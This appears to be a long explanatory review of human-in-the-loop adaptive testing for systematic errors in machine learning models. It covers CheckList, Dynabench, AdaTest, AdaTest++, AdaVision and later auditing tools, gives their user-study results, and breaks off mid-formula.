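# Human-guided search for systematic errors in machine learning models, and its cost when testing must be repeated

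## What systematic errors are, and how people first searched for them by hand

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its average accuracy on data held back from training. A model with high average accuracy can still fail on nearly every input of a particular kind. Human-guided search is a way of finding those kinds of input. A person checks how the model under test (the target model) handles a few inputs and marks which outputs are wrong. The search uses those marks to choose the next inputs, so it increasingly focuses on inputs where the model is likely to fail. Research papers mostly call this human-in-the-loop adaptive testing. It grew out of about a decade of methods in which people did most of the searching themselves. A new version of a model can fail on different kinds of input, so people must repeat much of that work with every release.

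Stop signs in snow are a good example. People testing Google's Cloud Vision service, which finds objects in photographs, discovered that it missed stop signs when snow covered part of them. Yet on a standard collection of labelled photographs the service had an average precision of 0.7 to 0.8 for the two categories they tested, stop signs and bicycles. (The measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms.) Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, ran that study with a tool they named AdaVision, and they wrote down the condition that such a failure has to meet. A test, in their sense, is an input together with a statement of what the model should do with it. A group $t$ is a set of inputs that share a feature a person can describe. The group is a systematic error (they say "bug") if

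$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X \mid t)}[\text{test}(x)\ \text{fails}] \;\gg\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X)}[\text{test}(x)\ \text{fails}]$$

The left side is the expected failure rate on inputs drawn from the group, and the right side is the expected failure rate on inputs in general. The $\gg$ has no fixed threshold, so the tester decides how much worse counts as "much worse". The condition also concerns fresh draws from the group. A dozen failures that someone searched for do not establish it, because the search selected for failures.

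An average error rate can hide this. Suppose that one stop sign in a thousand has snow on it, and that a detector misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 5.08% instead of 5%. In a test set of 10,000 signs, about ten would be snowy, and the detector would miss about eight of them along with roughly 500 other signs. Nobody would have tagged the snowy ones either, because most evaluation sets lack the annotations needed to sort errors into groups, as Gao and colleagues point out. Held-out data also tends to have the same gaps as the training data, since both usually come from the same collection.

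Even sorting the test set by the right feature may not reveal a systematic error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, trained on sentences from film reviews to tell positive from negative. About 18% of the validation sentences contained a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. But on simple made-up sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When some neutral words stood between the negation and the positive word, the failure rates were 74.0% for BERT and 30.2% for RoBERTa. The negations in the film reviews were evidently not the kinds that the models got wrong.

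### The four jobs in a search

Finding a systematic error takes four pieces of work, and the methods differ mainly in who does each.

1. Choose where to look: snow, night, sarcasm, a rare dialect.
2. Produce the inputs, by writing them, photographing them or finding them in a collection.
3. Judge the outputs. Whoever or whatever does this is the oracle. The job includes throwing out invalid tests, those with an unrealistic or off-topic input or a wrong expected answer.
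4. Name the group that fails.

The last job matters because a developer can learn little from an unsorted pile of failed inputs. From a description such as "stop signs partly covered by snow", she can tell what data to collect and perhaps where not to deploy the system yet.

### Mistakes that the model makes with confidence

Classifiers usually return a confidence score with each label, and testers had long looked for errors by inspecting the inputs with the lowest scores, where errors are more common. Errors found this way are called "known unknowns". In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost searched for "unknown unknowns", inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

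Their case was a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their brands away from it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right on 95% of the pages in each class, only about one page in 20,000 is hate speech that it labels harmless. Someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one such error, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech. Missed hate speech may also never be discovered, whereas missed credit-card fraud eventually leads a customer to complain.

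Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to find web pages that the model would misclassify. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the model got wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided each page's correct label.

Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, the judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, and workers could not tell whether they were playing well. The second version immediately showed the model's classification and credited a provisional bonus. Workers then looked for easy errors, which were harmless pages that the model flagged, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the model was wrong about them. So the researchers split the task in two, one for each direction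 of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly. Finally, they tied the bonus to the model's confidence score. A mistake at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less.

They compared the game with the usual quality check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of the confidence score. A classifier of adult content had misclassified 16% of the pages inspected in the quality check and more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted in the game. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. A quarter of the errors from the game were pages that the model had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors from the quality check were pages it had narrowly misclassified.

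These percentages probably overstate how well the game worked. Workers saw the model's output before submitting a page, so the percentages leave out the pages they tried and dropped and the time they spent searching. Errors found per hour of human work would be a fairer comparison. The evidence on severity does not have this problem and is the more interesting result.

To check whether the finds were systematic errors or just oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the workers' finds alone to tell the missed pages from the false alarms, then tested it on finds they had kept out of its training. It did well, which it could hardly have done if the finds were unrelated outliers. It did poorly on the errors from the quality check, so the two procedures were finding different kinds of errors. The workers had done the first two jobs and the judges the third. The fourth was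 still undone, because the experiment implies that failing groups existed but does not name any of them.

If a model's confident mistakes cluster together, software can use that pattern to find them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method based on this idea, in which people only have to answer questions about labels. Its example is a classifier whose training pictures contain only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour. It would then label white dogs, the group the method needs to find, as cats with high confidence.

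The method needs a pool of unlabelled inputs that the model has assigned with high confidence to one class of interest $c$, such as "cat", and a limited number of questions to an oracle. It has two steps.

The first step divides the pool into partitions. A standard pattern-mining algorithm generates candidate descriptions, each a combination of conditions on the input's features. A greedy procedure then picks descriptions until they cover the whole pool. It gives priority to short descriptions whose matching inputs are similar to one another, in features and in the model's confidence, and different from the inputs in other partitions.

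The second step decides which partition to draw from, and treats the choice as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts (a multi-armed bandit, in the jargon). The payoff of asking about input $x$ is

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

where $o(x)$ is the oracle's label. A confident mistake earns 1, less a charge for the oracle's effort; $\gamma$ was 0.2, and for texts the cost rose with length. After one draw from every partition, each further question goes to the partition with the highest sum of two terms, its average payoff so far and a bonus that is larger the less often the search has tried it. Drawing also uses a partition up, so the algorithm gives old payoffs less weight as the partition shrinks.

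Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on 10,000 sentences labelled for sentiment, 10,000 labelled as subjective or objective, 50,000 Amazon reviews (training on electronics, testing on books) and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with the colour bias planted in the training half. The pool held the inputs with confidence above 0.65, and the search could query up to 20% of it. The partitions concentrated the mistakes, whose spread had 32–37% lower entropy than with random partitions of the same sizes. The new bandit algorithm lost the least payoff, compared with always choosing the best partition, on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an older bandit algorithm did slightly better. On the pictures, the search kept returning to a partition of brown dogs, and to one of white chihuahuas until none were left. It made fewer queries about white cats, which the training data had contained.

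The datasets' own labels served as the oracle, with no person involved, so the experiments measure how well the search uses its questions, but not how long people take to answer them or how often they answer wrongly. The 20% budget could also require many labels, up to 2,500 for one class of one model, because the test half of the picture set held 12,500 images. However many questions it asks, the search can only find what is already in the pool. It cannot find a snowy stop sign if the pool has no photo of one, whereas the workers in the 2011 game could search the whole web. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the two ideas by learning readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions and asking crowd workers to contradict them.

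The partition descriptions helped only partly with naming. For pictures, they consisted of image patches, and a human still had to look at the patches and recognize a chihuahua.

### Tests that people write

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, borrows from software engineering, where testers write many small checks of single behaviours without looking at the code inside. The tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities that a language model should have whatever its task, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test:

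- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, for instance the city in an airline complaint, and fails if the prediction moves.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two need no labelled data, since they only compare the model's answers before and after the change.

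Templates let a tester create many tests at once. From a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and a word list for each slot, the software generates every combination, and one expected answer covers them all. A language model suggests words for the slots, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones. The tester therefore does most of the judging in advance, once per template. Naming a group takes almost no effort because the tester does it before testing, but the search only covers groups that somebody thought of.

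Models from 2019 and 2020 did badly on these tests, though the results are now dated. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90–100% of the tests in which the negation came at the end of the sentence. Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when only a place name changed. A question-answering model that scored 93.2 out of 100 on its benchmark failed every test of the kind "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

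Two studies give a sense of the labour involved. In the first, the Microsoft team behind one of those services spent about five hours using CheckList with the researchers, who helped with the programming. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs in a product that it and its customers had tested for years. In the second, 18 people with some training in language processing each had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. Six got no guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the template tools.

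| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and an outsider who rated them again reached nearly the same totals. Most of the increase in bugs found came from giving testers the list of capabilities alone. Adding templates produced about forty times as many cases per test but, with six people per condition, no clear further increase in bugs. The unaided testers therefore seem to have been held back by not knowing which capabilities to test.

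*A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes how CheckList was used, without its inventors present, to test an in-house detector of offensive content at Microsoft. Five annotators worked independently from the same written guidelines, and each wrote 18 to 25 templates. They wrote 5–7 templates in an hour, covering one or two capabilities, and a full set took between half a working day and two days.

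The same model then failed 38% of the tests from one annotator's set and 20% of those from another's, with the other three sets in between. Part of this spread arises because not every annotator covered every capability, but failure rates also differed within a single capability. On violent content, the model failed 0.2% of the tests from one annotator and 21% of those from another. Anyone who had hired only the first would have concluded that the model handled violent content well. A failure rate from hand-written templates evidently depends about as much on who wrote the templates as on the model. Bhatt and colleagues could not tell a good template set from a poor one in advance, and they had no rule for when to stop writing templates.

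They also retrained the model on part of the first annotator's tests. Its failure rate on the unused part fell to 4%, and on the four sets by other people it fell by 7 to 23 percentage points, so the model had learned more than one person's phrasing. The team's fixed test set of 10,000 examples had not revealed the errors, and it did not reveal the repair either, since the overall score (F1, again out of 100) went from 79.94 to 79.75.

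In interviews, the annotators said that inventing vocabulary and templates from scratch was hard. It was also hard to tell which templates were good without an immediate response from the model.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform of the same name that shows annotators the model's response live. An annotator often starts from a piece of text and a target label. In the inference task, for instance, she gets a passage and has to write a statement that contradicts it but that the model will label as something else. If the model gets it wrong, she can explain why she thinks it did, and other people check that her own label was right, which removes invalid tests. At the end of a round, the organisers bring in a stronger model, usually one trained on the examples so far, and the next round begins.

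| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (does one text follow from another?) | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The percentages are not comparable across tasks because the interfaces and models differ. They also come from models from around 2020. Inference models that scored above 90% on the older benchmarks scored below 50% on the second and third rounds of this one.

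In Dynabench's sentiment task, annotators who edited a real sentence from a review wrote more varied examples than those who started from nothing. For hate speech, the organisers stopped using anonymous crowds and instead hired and trained analysts, who also recorded which group each text attacked and how. Those records come closest to the fourth job. Dynabench's other tasks mostly yield single examples with optional comments, and someone still has to sort the examples into groups.

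Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections. People trying to fool a model write unnatural text, and question-answering models trained only on such text got worse on ordinary questions, though training on a mixture of both kinds avoided this. Because annotators may fixate on the weaknesses of one model, Kiela and colleagues recommend having them try to fool several different models, and scoring every new model on all earlier rounds as well. They also limited the platform to tasks with a checkable answer, because it is much less clear what counts as fooling a model that writes free text.

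Creating and checking one example for the first three inference rounds cost about \$1.00, compared with \$0.50 and \$0.64 for two ordinary datasets. At that price, the whole inference collection would cost roughly \$170,000. Finding an error also costs more as the models improve. By the later inference rounds, crowd workers had a confirmed success rate of less than one in ten. (This is hard to reconcile with the 33% in the table; presumably one figure counts attempts and the other counts the examples that were kept.) In the question-answering work, each valid example also took longer to produce when the model was stronger.

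Inventing inputs was the slow part of both CheckList and Dynabench. Bhatt and colleagues noted that people generally find it easier to check a proposed example than to write one, and suggested that software draft the templates for humans to verify. AdaTest, a 2022 tool for testing language models, and the later AdaVision divide the work in roughly this way.

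## Running a guided search on a language model

AdaTest, described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), uses a large language model to write test inputs, while a person mostly reads, accepts and sorts them. The language model can produce hundreds of tests quickly, though many of them are invalid. A search with AdaTest involves two models, this generator and the target model being tested. Ribeiro and Lundberg used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the generator in their experiments.

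### One round of the search

The expectation in a test can be loose. If a sentiment classifier chooses between positive, neutral and negative, the test "I am a racial minority" might only require that the answer is not negative. A test for a translation system might require that the output contains a certain word. Running a test produces a failure score, which can be a simple pass or fail. A continuous score, such as the target model's confidence in the wrong label, is more useful because it also shows which passing tests came close to failing.

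The tests sit in a tree of groups, which Ribeiro and Lundberg call topics. It works like the folders on a computer: a group named "Sensitive" might contain the subgroups "Racial" and "Immigration". The tester opens one group, and a round then goes like this:

1. The software picks some tests from the open group (seven by default) and writes them out as a list.
2. The generator continues the list with one new item. The software repeats this, usually 25 to 150 times and with several different lists.
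3. The target model processes all the proposals, and the software sorts them by failure score.
4. The tester reads the top few, adds the valid ones to the group and ignores the rest. If some of them have something in common, the tester can move them to a new subgroup.
5. The next round picks its seven examples from the enlarged group.

The choice of examples in step 1 steers the search. The software scores each stored test by multiplying several factors, adds the highest-scoring test to the list, and repeats this until the list is full. After membership of the open group, the failure score counts most. The other factors add variety. The software adds random noise to the failure scores and skips each test with 25% probability, so that one extreme failure is not always chosen first. It also lowers the score of any test that resembles one already on the list, measuring similarity with embeddings,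 which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. Finally, it reverses the list to put the worst failures last, because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what a language model writes next.

Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a bare list worked better than a list with instructions, and that asking for one item at a time gave more varied tests than asking for many at once. If the open group is empty, the software takes examples from neighbouring groups and labels each with its group's name. The generator can then write the first tests for the empty group from little more than that group's name.

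In one of their user studies, a participant was testing a sentiment classifier and accepted these four suggestions one after another:

| Order | Suggested test | Classifier's confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| First | "This is not good" | 0 |
| Second | "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 |
| Third | "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.6 |
| Fourth | "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

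All four sentences are negative. The classifier got the first right easily, and its score of 0.28 on the second is far from a confident mistake. But the second sentence was closer to failing than the first, so accepting it gave the generator a better example to imitate, and the same happened with the third. On the fourth, a sentence that any restaurant customer might write, the classifier gave the wrong answer with near certainty. Because this process is hill climbing, a tester can begin with tests that the model passes.

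Step 4 needs a person to separate real errors from invalid tests, because sorting by failure score brings both to the top. A good model "fails" any test whose expected answer is wrong. For example, in a group of tests where the output should not be negative, the generator proposed "I am tired of being silenced". The classifier correctly labelled it negative, so the test got a high failure score. The generator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as a reasonable share of the top proposals is valid.

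Because of the sorting, the counts in a group don't estimate its failure rate either. If 40 of 50 saved tests were failures, that would not mean that the target model fails on 80% of such inputs. The search is good at finding places to look. Ribeiro and Lundberg filled the group "Sensitive" with tests from a CheckList suite that had found no errors of this type in commercial services. The first round of suggestions revealed that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. The subgroup on immigration had only borderline cases at first, so they opened it and asked for more, and the next round contained clear failures such as "I am an undocumented new hire". A few more rounds led to the topics of homelessness, illness and disability, where the service confidently labelled sentences such as "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing" as negative.

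### Why the first repair often creates a new error

AdaTest has an outer loop for repairing the target model. The tester trains the model further on the failed tests, mixed with some original training data so that the model keeps its old abilities, then searches the changed model again.

The immigration tests show why the second search matters. Ribeiro and Lundberg had trained RoBERTa-Large to classify sentiment, and it labelled neutral remarks about immigrants as negative. Further training on the failed tests fixed this, but the model then labelled almost everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations", which should count as negative in this task. Every immigration example in the repair data was labelled neutral, so the rule "immigration means neutral" fitted them as well as the distinction the testers had in mind. Ribeiro and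 Lundberg added the new failures, labelled negative, and trained the model again. It then handled both kinds of sentence.

A repair can also be too narrow. A model may do well on the subgroups the tester found and still get "I have a work visa" wrong. Microsoft says in its own account of the tool that a few rounds greatly reduce accidental new errors but cannot guarantee that no other shortcuts remain.

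Ribeiro and Lundberg measured how often this happens with two RoBERTa models, one for sentiment and one for spotting duplicate questions. They used the published CheckList suites and counted a group of tests as failed if the model got more than 20% of them wrong. Before any repair, the sentiment model failed 11 of 39 groups and the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53. For six of the failed groups in each task, they made repair data in two ways. They either took 50 tests from the CheckList suite or started from five tests and ran the AdaTest loop until new failures became hard to find. The loop took about three rounds for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced roughly 40 to 55 tests per group.

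The AdaTest data repaired the groups it was made for and some others, and almost never pushed a previously good group over the 20% line, whereas the CheckList data often did. The evaluation used CheckList's own tests, which should, if anything, have favoured CheckList. Part of the difference may come from the generator's more varied sentences. But retesting also seems to matter, because data from only the first round of AdaTest tended to break other groups too.

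Repairing the duplicate-question model with AdaTest data raised its accuracy on PAWS, a collection of question pairs with scrambled word order, from 44.4% to 53.8%. Repairing it with CheckList data instead lowered that accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%. Each repair reduced accuracy on ordinary validation data by slightly less than one percentage point.

A test can't be reused after a model has trained on it, because a correct answer is no longer evidence once the model has seen it. Ribeiro and Lundberg do not consider this a problem, because AdaTest makes new tests easy to write. But a person must still do another round of testing after each repair.

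### How many more failures people found

The main study had ten participants with a background in machine learning and language processing. They tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used to suggest the next word in a text. Each participant did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList. Each task began with a given group and four tests that the model passed, and the participant tried to find as many failures in that group as possible. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers built a web interface for CheckList that also showed the model's response immediately.

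Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers had removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by one test. Older CheckList suites had recorded error rates of 4% and 0% for the same classifier in two of these groups. Some of the new errors depended on tiny changes in wording that people would probably not think to write a template for. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

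The factor of five applies to a fairly easy version of the task. The researchers had already chosen where to look, and they counted failed tests, which may all come from the same few systematic errors. Removing near-duplicates was reasonable, but it probably also removed much of the templates' advantage.

For the second study, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 people in the United States who had no background in programming or data science. Half considered themselves progressive and half conservative. The participants tested the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, by looking for acceptable political statements that it would score as toxic. For both left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes with an improved version of the Dynabench interface and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

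Since AdaTest always came second, some of that gain could reflect what people had learned about the model in the first five minutes. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated this effect from how much participants improved at the Dynabench-style task between their first and second topic, and got a factor of 2.5, which they call a loose upper bound. Even if learning accounted for the full factor of 2.5, AdaTest would still be about four times as fast.

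Participants were supposed to use only statements they would feel comfortable posting online, and to role-play someone with opposing views when writing tests for the other political side. Six additional people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements in the failures for their own side. They approved tests by people who shared their politics twice as often as tests by people who were role-playing. The generator and interface were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the person accepting the suggestions. For tests like these, the choice of human judge affects which tests are valid, and a quick search by someone outside the affected group will produce many failures that the group would not recognise.

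Ribeiro and Lundberg also report on teams that used the tool in their own work. One team was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". It had already tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. After a five-minute demonstration, two team members searched for an hour. They found errors on kinds of sentences they had never thought to test, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found errors they believed they had fixed.

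One of them then spent about three hours on repairs and ran into the same problem as with immigration. Once the model had learned to recognise passive sentences like "the experiment will be run next week" as tasks, it also labelled "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task. This error showed up in the next round. On two newly collected datasets, the model trained with the AdaTest data had F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the model trained with the team's earlier GPT-3 data.

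Microsoft compares the four hours of this work with the three months before it. The comparison slightly favors AdaTest, because the person doing the repairs already knew everything the team had learned in those months. It also covers only one team. Still, the team had been using the same generator for the same purpose, so the improvement probably came from the loop.

### Asking for tests in plain words

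A tester using AdaTest can steer the generator only by accepting examples, and does not know how the next suggestions will resemble them. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, saw this as the tool's main weakness, because people had to supply the first ideas themselves and the software largely set the direction after that. Their extended version, AdaTest++, has a box where the tester can type a request, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also keeps the whole tree of groups in view, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, and offers "Not sure" as a third verdict beside pass and fail.

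To help less experienced testers write good requests, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers test a sentiment classifier. Each had more than seven years of experience studying the social effects of algorithms. Sometimes these experts began with what they already knew about language models, for example that negation and sarcasm are difficult for them. At other times they started from a failure and tried to explain it. One expert saw that the classifier labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misclassify any sentence that gave good news before bad news.

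Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five ready-made requests that testers could edit. Testers use the first to get tests in a certain style about a certain subject, and the second to get tests that contain a given phrase. The third has a gap for the generator to fill, as in "The employee gives their best effort but {slightly negative attribute}". Testers use the fourth to get variations on tests they have selected, and the fifth to get a list of the kinds of test that a subject area might need.

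Six practitioners from a large technology company then tried the tool in one-hour sessions that included 30 minutes of unsupervised testing while they thought aloud. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier and started with some existing tests in 13 groups, such as age and religion. The other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, the same model that generated the tests.

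| Average per participant | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passed tests saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Groups created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures from tests that participants wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from suggestions similar to earlier tests | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Failures from the first three ready-made requests | 10.1 | 7.3 |

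Participants using AdaTest++ saved about 0.8 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues report rates from earlier studies of 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList, so AdaTest++ was no faster than its predecessor. But its users had a harder task, because researchers in the earlier studies had given people a specific group and some tests to start from. The study had six participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the new features helped. It is more informative about how people think during a search.

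Participants usually started with whatever was at hand. One noticed a children's maths book in the room and asked the bot arithmetic questions, and another tried questions they would normally type into a search engine. Later, more of the ideas came from the bot's surprising answers to the generator's suggestions. One participant saw the bot answer a question by repeating it, made a new group for this, and collected more examples while looking for something else.

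The ready-made requests helped participants test ideas they already had. One participant, who suspected that the bot invented evidence, asked the generator for questions like "Please show me proof that {a thing we know to be true}", and then for the same questions about things known to be false. When asked to prove that the earth is round, the bot answered that the evidence came from ancient myths and legends. Another participant concluded that the sentiment classifier classified any explanation of a socially stigmatised situation as negative. The participant formed this idea in one group, then rewrote the request for criminal records and later for religion. A request about criminal history produced eight failures.

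The participants were less good at trying to prove themselves wrong. One who suspected a bias against Mormons asked only for sentences that showed it, and without neutral or favourable sentences about Mormons for comparison, could not tell whether the mention of Mormons caused the failures. Two participants who believed that the bot could not do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right, so they had no failure rate to compare. One of them kept adding "+ 5" to a sum until the bot failed. Participants also found it difficult to decide when they had enough evidence to move on. The tool could help by suggesting counterexamples, and Rastogi and colleagues list this kind of support as future work.

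Participants marked about 13% of the saved tests of the bot as "Not sure", compared with 3% for the classifier. Some of these tests were matters of opinion, such as the most popular place to go skiing. Others were odd questions, such as what 4 times 8 is if 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27. The bot answered 32, and the tester could not say whether that was a failure because the task description did not specify what the bot should do with a false premise. A faster generator would not have solved this problem.

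The participants created 27 groups of their own across the two tasks, and only two of those groups overlapped. So people using the same generator still searched mostly different areas.

### Who does what in later tools

One response is to let software suggest where to look. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) presents Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to generate concepts related to the subject of the test and arranges them in a network. It then recommends relevant concepts that differ from one another, because testers otherwise tend to stay close to their first ideas. Testers can then create the tests with whatever method they prefer. Amplio, the tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), looks for thinly covered areas in an existing collection of texts and offers three ways to fill them, all controlled by the tester. Eighteen professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their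 weaknesses, used it to write varied attacks.

Tools from 2026 mostly deal with chatbots and harmful answers. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool in which the tester writes a short portrait of a person, then picks existing prompts for a language model to rewrite as that person might have put them. Eleven practitioners tried it and were often surprised by the directions their own portraits led to. They still did a lot of the writing themselves, and editing prompts by hand was the most frequent activity, at 34% of all recorded actions.

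In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) decided for each activity in the auditing process whether software should do it, help people do it or not be used. Their system, HAAC, tests shopping assistants. It differs from AdaTest mainly by using software in judging as well.

| Job | AdaTest | AdaTest++ | HAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Person opens a group; generator can suggest new ones | Person can describe it in plain words | Person sets the shopper, product and type of failure; software can suggest them |
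| Producing inputs | Mostly the generator | Generator on request, person writes some | Generator offers three; person sends, edits or ignores them |
| Judging outputs | Person | Person, with "Not sure" as an option | Software flags failures; person confirms or dismisses them |
| Naming groups | Person builds a tree | Person builds a tree | Software sorts reports into categories, most of them fixed in advance |

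In February 2026, 71 students tested a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each spent 12 minutes with the software's help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. About half of the students (35) never succeeded, which suggests that failures are much harder to find in a 2025 model than in the classifiers of 2022.

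The suggestions led individual students to use 3.3 different strategies on average instead of 2.5. As a group, however, the students had already covered every strategy without help. Twenty-four said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, and six said they began to imitate the suggestions in their own prompts.

It is less clear how much of the higher success rate is real. The students decided whether their own attempts had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they could see the software's verdict when they did. The software flagged a failure in 89% of the assistant's answers, and several students complained that it flagged harmless ones. Yet in 96% of the flagged cases, they recorded the same type of failure as the software. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. But they counted only 51 of 310 assisted attempts as successes, so they must have rejected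 many of the software's verdicts without changing its labels. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate does not separate better attacks from changed judgements, and suggest that experts who do not know the condition should judge the conversations.

The AdaTest interface, by comparison, requires the tester to decide on every test, because a test enters the tree only if the tester puts it there. HAAC also formally leaves the final decision to a person. But a person who only has to confirm a finished verdict seems to contribute less than one who has to form it, even though both count as "human in the loop".

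*AutoTestForge* (2025), a framework that can generate tests automatically, recommends using software alone for routine testing and people for critical functions. In its experiments, tests made by people exposed errors in large language models at a higher rate than generated tests, possibly because a generator tends to write inputs that are typical for language models.

A single input may also not be enough to test a chatbot. *AdaT²* (2026) points out that an agent may rightly accept a request in one conversation and refuse the same request in another, depending on what the two sides have already established. AdaTest's list of seven sentences cannot include that history. The version of HAAC that the students used was also mainly for single messages, and Park and colleagues added support for longer conversations after the study.

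## Running a guided search on an image model

AdaVision applies AdaTest's procedure to models that classify images, find objects in them or describe them in words. It takes its tests from a collection of several billion existing pictures, whereas AdaTest generates new sentences. The tester types a description such as "stop sign" and marks a few of the pictures that the search returns. The next search returns pictures that are more like the target model's mistakes.

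### One round of the search

Searching for pictures with words requires embeddings that place both in the same space. Gao and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures to place a picture's embedding close to that of a text describing it. Their pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the public web. The non-profit LAION had released the list with CLIP embeddings and an index for finding the closest ones quickly.

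A search for failures on stop signs goes like this:

1. The software computes the embedding of the words "stop sign" and fetches the pictures with the closest embeddings.
2. The target model processes these pictures.
3. The tester marks a small number of results as pass, fail or off-topic, and gives priority to the failures.
4. The software picks up to three on-topic pictures that the tester has marked, preferring failures, and mixes their embeddings with the embedding of the words. The result is the next query.
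5. The software fetches new pictures, drops those that closely resemble earlier ones, and sorts the rest so that likely failures come first. The tester then marks a few more.

The tester removes invalid tests by marking them "off-topic". These include pictures without a stop sign, which the search returned by mistake, and pictures that would be unrealistic where the model is meant to work. The tester can also rename the group between rounds. If several of the missed signs have snow on them, the tester can change "stop sign" to "stop sign partly covered by snow" and continue the search from the more precise description. The tester therefore names the failing group during the search and doesn't have to sort through errors afterwards.

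### How the next query mixes words and pictures

The query in step 4 steers the search. Each marked picture $x$ gets a score of

$$1 - y\,s(x)$$

where $y$ is $1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure, and $s(x)$ is the target model's confidence, between 0 and 1. A confident mistake scores close to 2, a confident correct answer close to 0, and hesitant answers fall in between. The software draws three pictures with probabilities proportional to these scores. Some commercial services don't return a confidence, in which case the software sets $s(x)$ to 1 throughout. Passes then score zero, and only failures steer the search once there are any.

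Next, the software averages the embeddings of the chosen pictures, with random weights, into one picture vector $q_i$. It blends this with the embedding of the words, $q_t$, by spherical interpolation, which gives each vector a weight:

$$q = w_i\,q_i + w_t\,q_t$$

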